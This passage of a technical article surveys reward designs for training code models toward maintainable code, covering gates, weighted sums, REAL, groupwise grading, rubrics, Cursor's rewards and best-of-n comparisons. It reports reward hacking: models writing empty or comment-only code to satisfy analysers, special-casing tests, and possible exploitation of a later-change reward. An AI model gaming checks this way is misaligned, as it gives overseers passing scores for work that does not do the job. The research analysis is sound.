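The untidy program that works (B) scores higher than the tidy one that doesn't (C) when α = 0.2, but lower when α = 0.5. C leads by 0.5 on quality and B leads by 0.2 on tests, so C scores higher when 0.5α > 0.2(1 − α), or α above about 0.29.

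With the gate, no quality score can make up for a failed test, but A still scores higher than B. Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums that let a high quality score offset a failed test. One of the methods they survey, Posterior-GRPO, adds a preference score only when the code has run successfully.

A gate has limits too. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, quality has no effect on training. Kadam also points out that a program can special-case its tests and still count as correct, however hard it is to maintain.

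How much α matters also depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences in quality when every program passes. Cursor left out this division when training Composer 2 to avoid that effect, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

### An experiment with a quality reward

Robeyns and Aitchison tested a weighted sum with three parts:

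reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests passed + 0.5 × quality

The format score checks that the answer contains one properly marked block of code. The quality score comes from a set of analysers that look for problems of maintainability, security, speed and reliability. Each problem adds to a total W according to its severity, from 0.5 for a minor remark and 2.5 for a medium problem to 10 for a critical one:

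quality = 1 / (1 + W)

These weights allow the kind of reversal shown above. A program that passes every test but has one medium problem gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × (1/3.5) = 0.64, while one that fails every test but has no reported problems gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70.

Standard programming puzzles were too simple to reveal most quality problems, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 new Python tasks. They then trained three small models with and without the quality score. The table shows results on tasks not used in training.

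| Model | Quality score, without → with quality reward | Tests passed, without → with quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 → 0.88 | 56.7% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 → 0.89 | 60.1% → 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 → 0.86 | 30.5% → 21.7% |

All three models wrote code with fewer reported problems. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's correctness fell by almost nine percentage points. The heavy weight on quality may have contributed, though we can't establish that from one comparison.

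To check that Qwen hadn't just learned to score well on the analysers, the researchers showed people pairs of programs, one from each version of the model, without saying which was which. In 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6–84.3%), people preferred the program from the version trained with the quality reward. This is good evidence that the reward improved something people notice, but it may not all be maintainability, because nobody tried to modify the code. That version of Qwen also passed more tests, so the raters may have noticed mistakes in the other version's programs.

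### What happens when only quality counts

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, a training method that combines tests with static analysis. When early experiments on a security benchmark rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write empty code or only comments, because an analyser finds no faults in a program with no instructions.

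The researchers later compared training runs that differed only in the reward. For maintainability, they used programming puzzles and scored a program's quality as 1 if the type checker MyPy found no problems and 0 otherwise. MyPy checks for missing type annotations and for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as dividing text by a number. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of their three Qwen2.5-Coder models.

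| Model and reward | Passed the tests | Passed the type check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| 0.5B, quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B, both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B, before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B, quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
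| 7B, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With quality as the only reward, the smallest model almost stopped solving problems, while the largest kept most of its ability. This may be because the largest model could easily add correct annotations to working code, so writing trivial programs would have increased its reward less. When rewarded for both quality and passing tests, the largest model passed as many tests as it did when rewarded for passing tests alone.

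The rows for tests alone also give evidence on whether a test reward harms the qualities it leaves out. The larger model's rate of passing the type check barely changed, so the reward neither helped nor harmed it much. But security got much worse. On database tasks, training on tests alone cut the share of the 7B model's programs that were safe from SQL injection (an attack that smuggles commands into a database query) from 88.2% to 5.9%, and the two smaller models also got much worse. A test reward can therefore do serious harm to a quality it doesn't measure, although this experiment shows that for security and not for maintainability.

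REAL uses a weighted sum rather than a gate, and gives code that can't run a reward of −1. An empty program that runs without error could still earn the quality part of the reward, but a working program can earn both parts. A gate would give the empty program no reward.

The measure of maintainability is narrow. Program B would pass the type check if someone added annotations, even though its formula would still be duplicated. As Kadam notes, the researchers also judged the trained models with the same analysers that had supplied the reward.

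A quality score for a whole program also doesn't identify which lines to change. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, link each warning from a static analyser to the tokens that caused it. In principle, this could penalise a bad line without penalising the correct code around it. The share of short Python problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved went from 46.0% to 65.3%, but they report only whether the code works, so the effect on style is unknown.

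### Ranking the programs that pass

A grader can also compare working programs with each other, which avoids the need for an absolute quality score. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used this method to train large models at Xiaomi. A second model reads all the attempts at a task, inspects the project and can run checks. It then ranks only the attempts that passed the tests, using five criteria:

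| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unwanted side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the rest of the code | 10% |

The ranking gives each passing program a factor between 0 and 1, and training then shares out the group's positive advantage accordingly:

advantage of a passing program = (1 − share of the group that passed) × its factor / average factor of the passing programs

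Suppose Programs A and B pass and two others fail. Without the ranking, A and B would each get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If A gets a factor of 1 and B gets 0.85, the average factor is 0.925, so A gets 0.5 × 1/0.925 = 0.54 and B gets 0.46. The failed programs stay at −0.5. Training still raises B's probability, but less than it raises A's.

The method skips groups in which every attempt passed, so it can't teach a model to write tidier solutions to problems it always solves. The criteria reward small changes and penalize unrelated restructuring. This should prevent needless edits, but it could discourage useful ones, such as replacing Program B's two formulas with a table while adding express items.

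Dong and colleagues trained a 310-billion-parameter model with and without the ranking. After 28 training steps, the version trained with the ranking solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, compared with 50.2% for the version trained without it. Claude Opus 5, which had not supplied the training grades, then graded anonymous solutions to 30 of the tasks for quality. Solutions from the version trained with the ranking averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the other version.

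By then, the version without the ranking was deteriorating, after solving 58.5% at step 20. The averages include failed attempts, so some of the quality gap may come from its collapse. Among passing solutions, the version with the ranking still had an average win rate of 69.8%. The judge used the same five criteria as the training, and no person reviewed the code, so the result shows that this version met the criteria better, not that maintainers would find its code easier to change.

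How the trainers apply the discount also matters. When Dong and colleagues reduced the advantages of lower-ranked programs without giving the difference to the others, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps, and results became unstable.

#### Reviewers' rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent first studies a project, including its coding style, and then writes a rubric for a particular task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a similar method to score changes without running them:

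score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A rubric for the shop might give 3 to the correct express price, 2 to keeping each rate in one place and 1 to clear names. Program B with both formulas updated would score (3 + 1)/6 = 0.67, and Program A would score 1. Their scores differ only because the rubric includes a criterion about where the rates are kept.

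Rubrics don't always measure maintainability. The reward criteria listed in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) concern which parts of the code the agent should change, whether it repeats useless checks and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps.

### What Cursor rewards

Cursor rewards correctness, brevity, coding style, good communication and adherence to software engineering principles, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Cursor also penalises the model for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The company watches for new habits during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct them. At one point, for example, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. The report gives no weights for these rewards and no comparison with a model trained without them, so their effect on maintainability is unknown.

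Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1). Raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does raising it from 15 to 24. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on a short task than late in a long one.

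The penalty is meant to make the model quick on easy requests while letting it think longer about hard ones. But it also applies to effort spent tidying up code. On a small task, merging two duplicated formulas raises the total reward only if the style reward exceeds the added penalty.

### Techniques compared at equal cost

Only 130 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review try to make AI-written code more readable or maintainable, compared with 335 for efficiency. About three quarters of the techniques improved the quality they targeted, but the studies did not report how more than a quarter of them affected correctness. Only 70 studies measured any quality other than the one they targeted.

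Many techniques also call the model several times, while the baseline calls it once. Kadam therefore compared them with best-of-n, a simple alternative that uses the same number of calls. The model writes n programs, and a ranking program discards those that fail the public tests and keeps the one with the fewest analyser warnings, weighted by importance.

Generating several programs and picking the tidiest is a demanding comparison because it requires no change to the model or its instructions. Suppose 30% of a model's working programs are tidy. The chance that at least one of four independent working programs is tidy is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, so a ranker that could recognise tidy code would more than double the share.

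The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B, one of four models in the main comparison. Every technique except the first had a budget of four calls. Cognitive complexity counts branches and gives extra weight to nested ones.

| Technique | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Quality instruction, best of four | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
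| Analyser feedback | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

The same analysers guided the ranking, the feedback and the training, so the issue count is not an independent measure. Cognitive complexity and the judge's score are independent, because none of those steps used them. Kadam's other independent measures were a judge from a different company, human ratings, and two security benchmarks that run tests and attacks against the code.

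With a single call, telling the model which quality to aim for added 4.0 to 7.1 issues per 1,000 lines for all four models. An instruction made code much less eroded in SlopCodeBench, but the results may not conflict, because that instruction listed specific faults to avoid, the programs were larger, and the two studies measured different things.

**Analyser feedback.** The model received up to three warnings at a time and revised its code. On every model, the revised code had over 60% fewer issues than a single unrevised program. But much of this improvement seems specific to the analyser, because Kadam's main judge rated the code lower than best-of-four's on all four models, and complexity did not consistently improve.

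Kadam trained the two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding only programs that passed the tests and had no warnings. This reduced issues by another 6.3 and 6.7 per 1,000 lines compared with best-of-four on the original models. The judges preferred the trained model's code in one of the two cases and found no clear difference in the other. Human raters scored every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-four, less than the margin of error of about 0.26.

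The training may have reduced correctness somewhat. Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+, an old set of short problems, fell from 96.1% to 88.3%. Kadam found no clear loss on programming contests held after the model's training data ended, but could have missed a loss smaller than about six points.

#### Why only one of 66 techniques won

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. On the main score for the quality each one targeted, 51 did better than a single program. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error, while 22 did clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would be expected to produce about two such wins.

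The main reason is that making extra attempts and choosing sensibly between them already provides much of the improvement. But the result doesn't show that the other 65 techniques have no value, since many of the margins of error were wide. Best-of-n also had an advantage in the comparison with techniques that target maintainability, because the main score there came from Pylint, the analyser whose warnings the best-of-n ranker used to choose programs. The security and efficiency scores came from running the code, so they were independent of the ranker.

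The comparison also puts training at a disadvantage, because most of the trained models used one call per task while best-of-n used about four. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but a model that learns to write cleaner code can then do it on the first attempt. Three of the ten training techniques did better on every measure of their target than best-of-n did when it chose between only two programs, though Kadam treats these counts only as a rough guide.

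Choosing by a proxy can also make the chosen code less correct. As best-of-n sampled more programs, the code chosen for both Gemma models had fewer issues but passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests. The ranking program used only the public tests and the warnings, so it sometimes ranked a cleaner but incorrect program above a correct one.

### Rewarding success at later changes

A reward could instead depend on what happens when someone modifies the program. After a model writes code that passes today's tests, a second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work, would receive the code and a new requirement:

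reward = share of later changes that succeed if today's tests pass, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an agent adds express items correctly in 95% of attempts with Program A and 80% with Program B. Their average rewards would be 0.95 and 0.80.

Kadam cites benchmarks that already measure something similar. SWE-CI infers maintainability from whether a project keeps working through a series of changes. In another study, programs with a high Maintainability Index failed more often after a requirement changed, so the index can be a poor substitute for trying a change. But these benchmarks test finished models, and none of the training methods above uses later changes as a reward.

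One obstacle is the extra compute. If a group has 16 attempts and each must go through three later changes, training needs 48 extra episodes for a single problem. The signal may also be weak, because a capable agent can often modify badly structured code. Erosion in SlopCodeBench predicted the next checkpoint's cost slightly better than its success, so a reward might work better if it also counted the effort each change took.

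A model could exploit this reward too. If it learned which changes usually follow, it could fill its programs with options for them, most of which a real shop would never use. If the same model wrote and modified the code, it might settle on a style that suits itself but not human maintainers. Trainers could take the later changes from the histories of real projects and keep them hidden, so that the model couldn't prepare for a short, predictable list.
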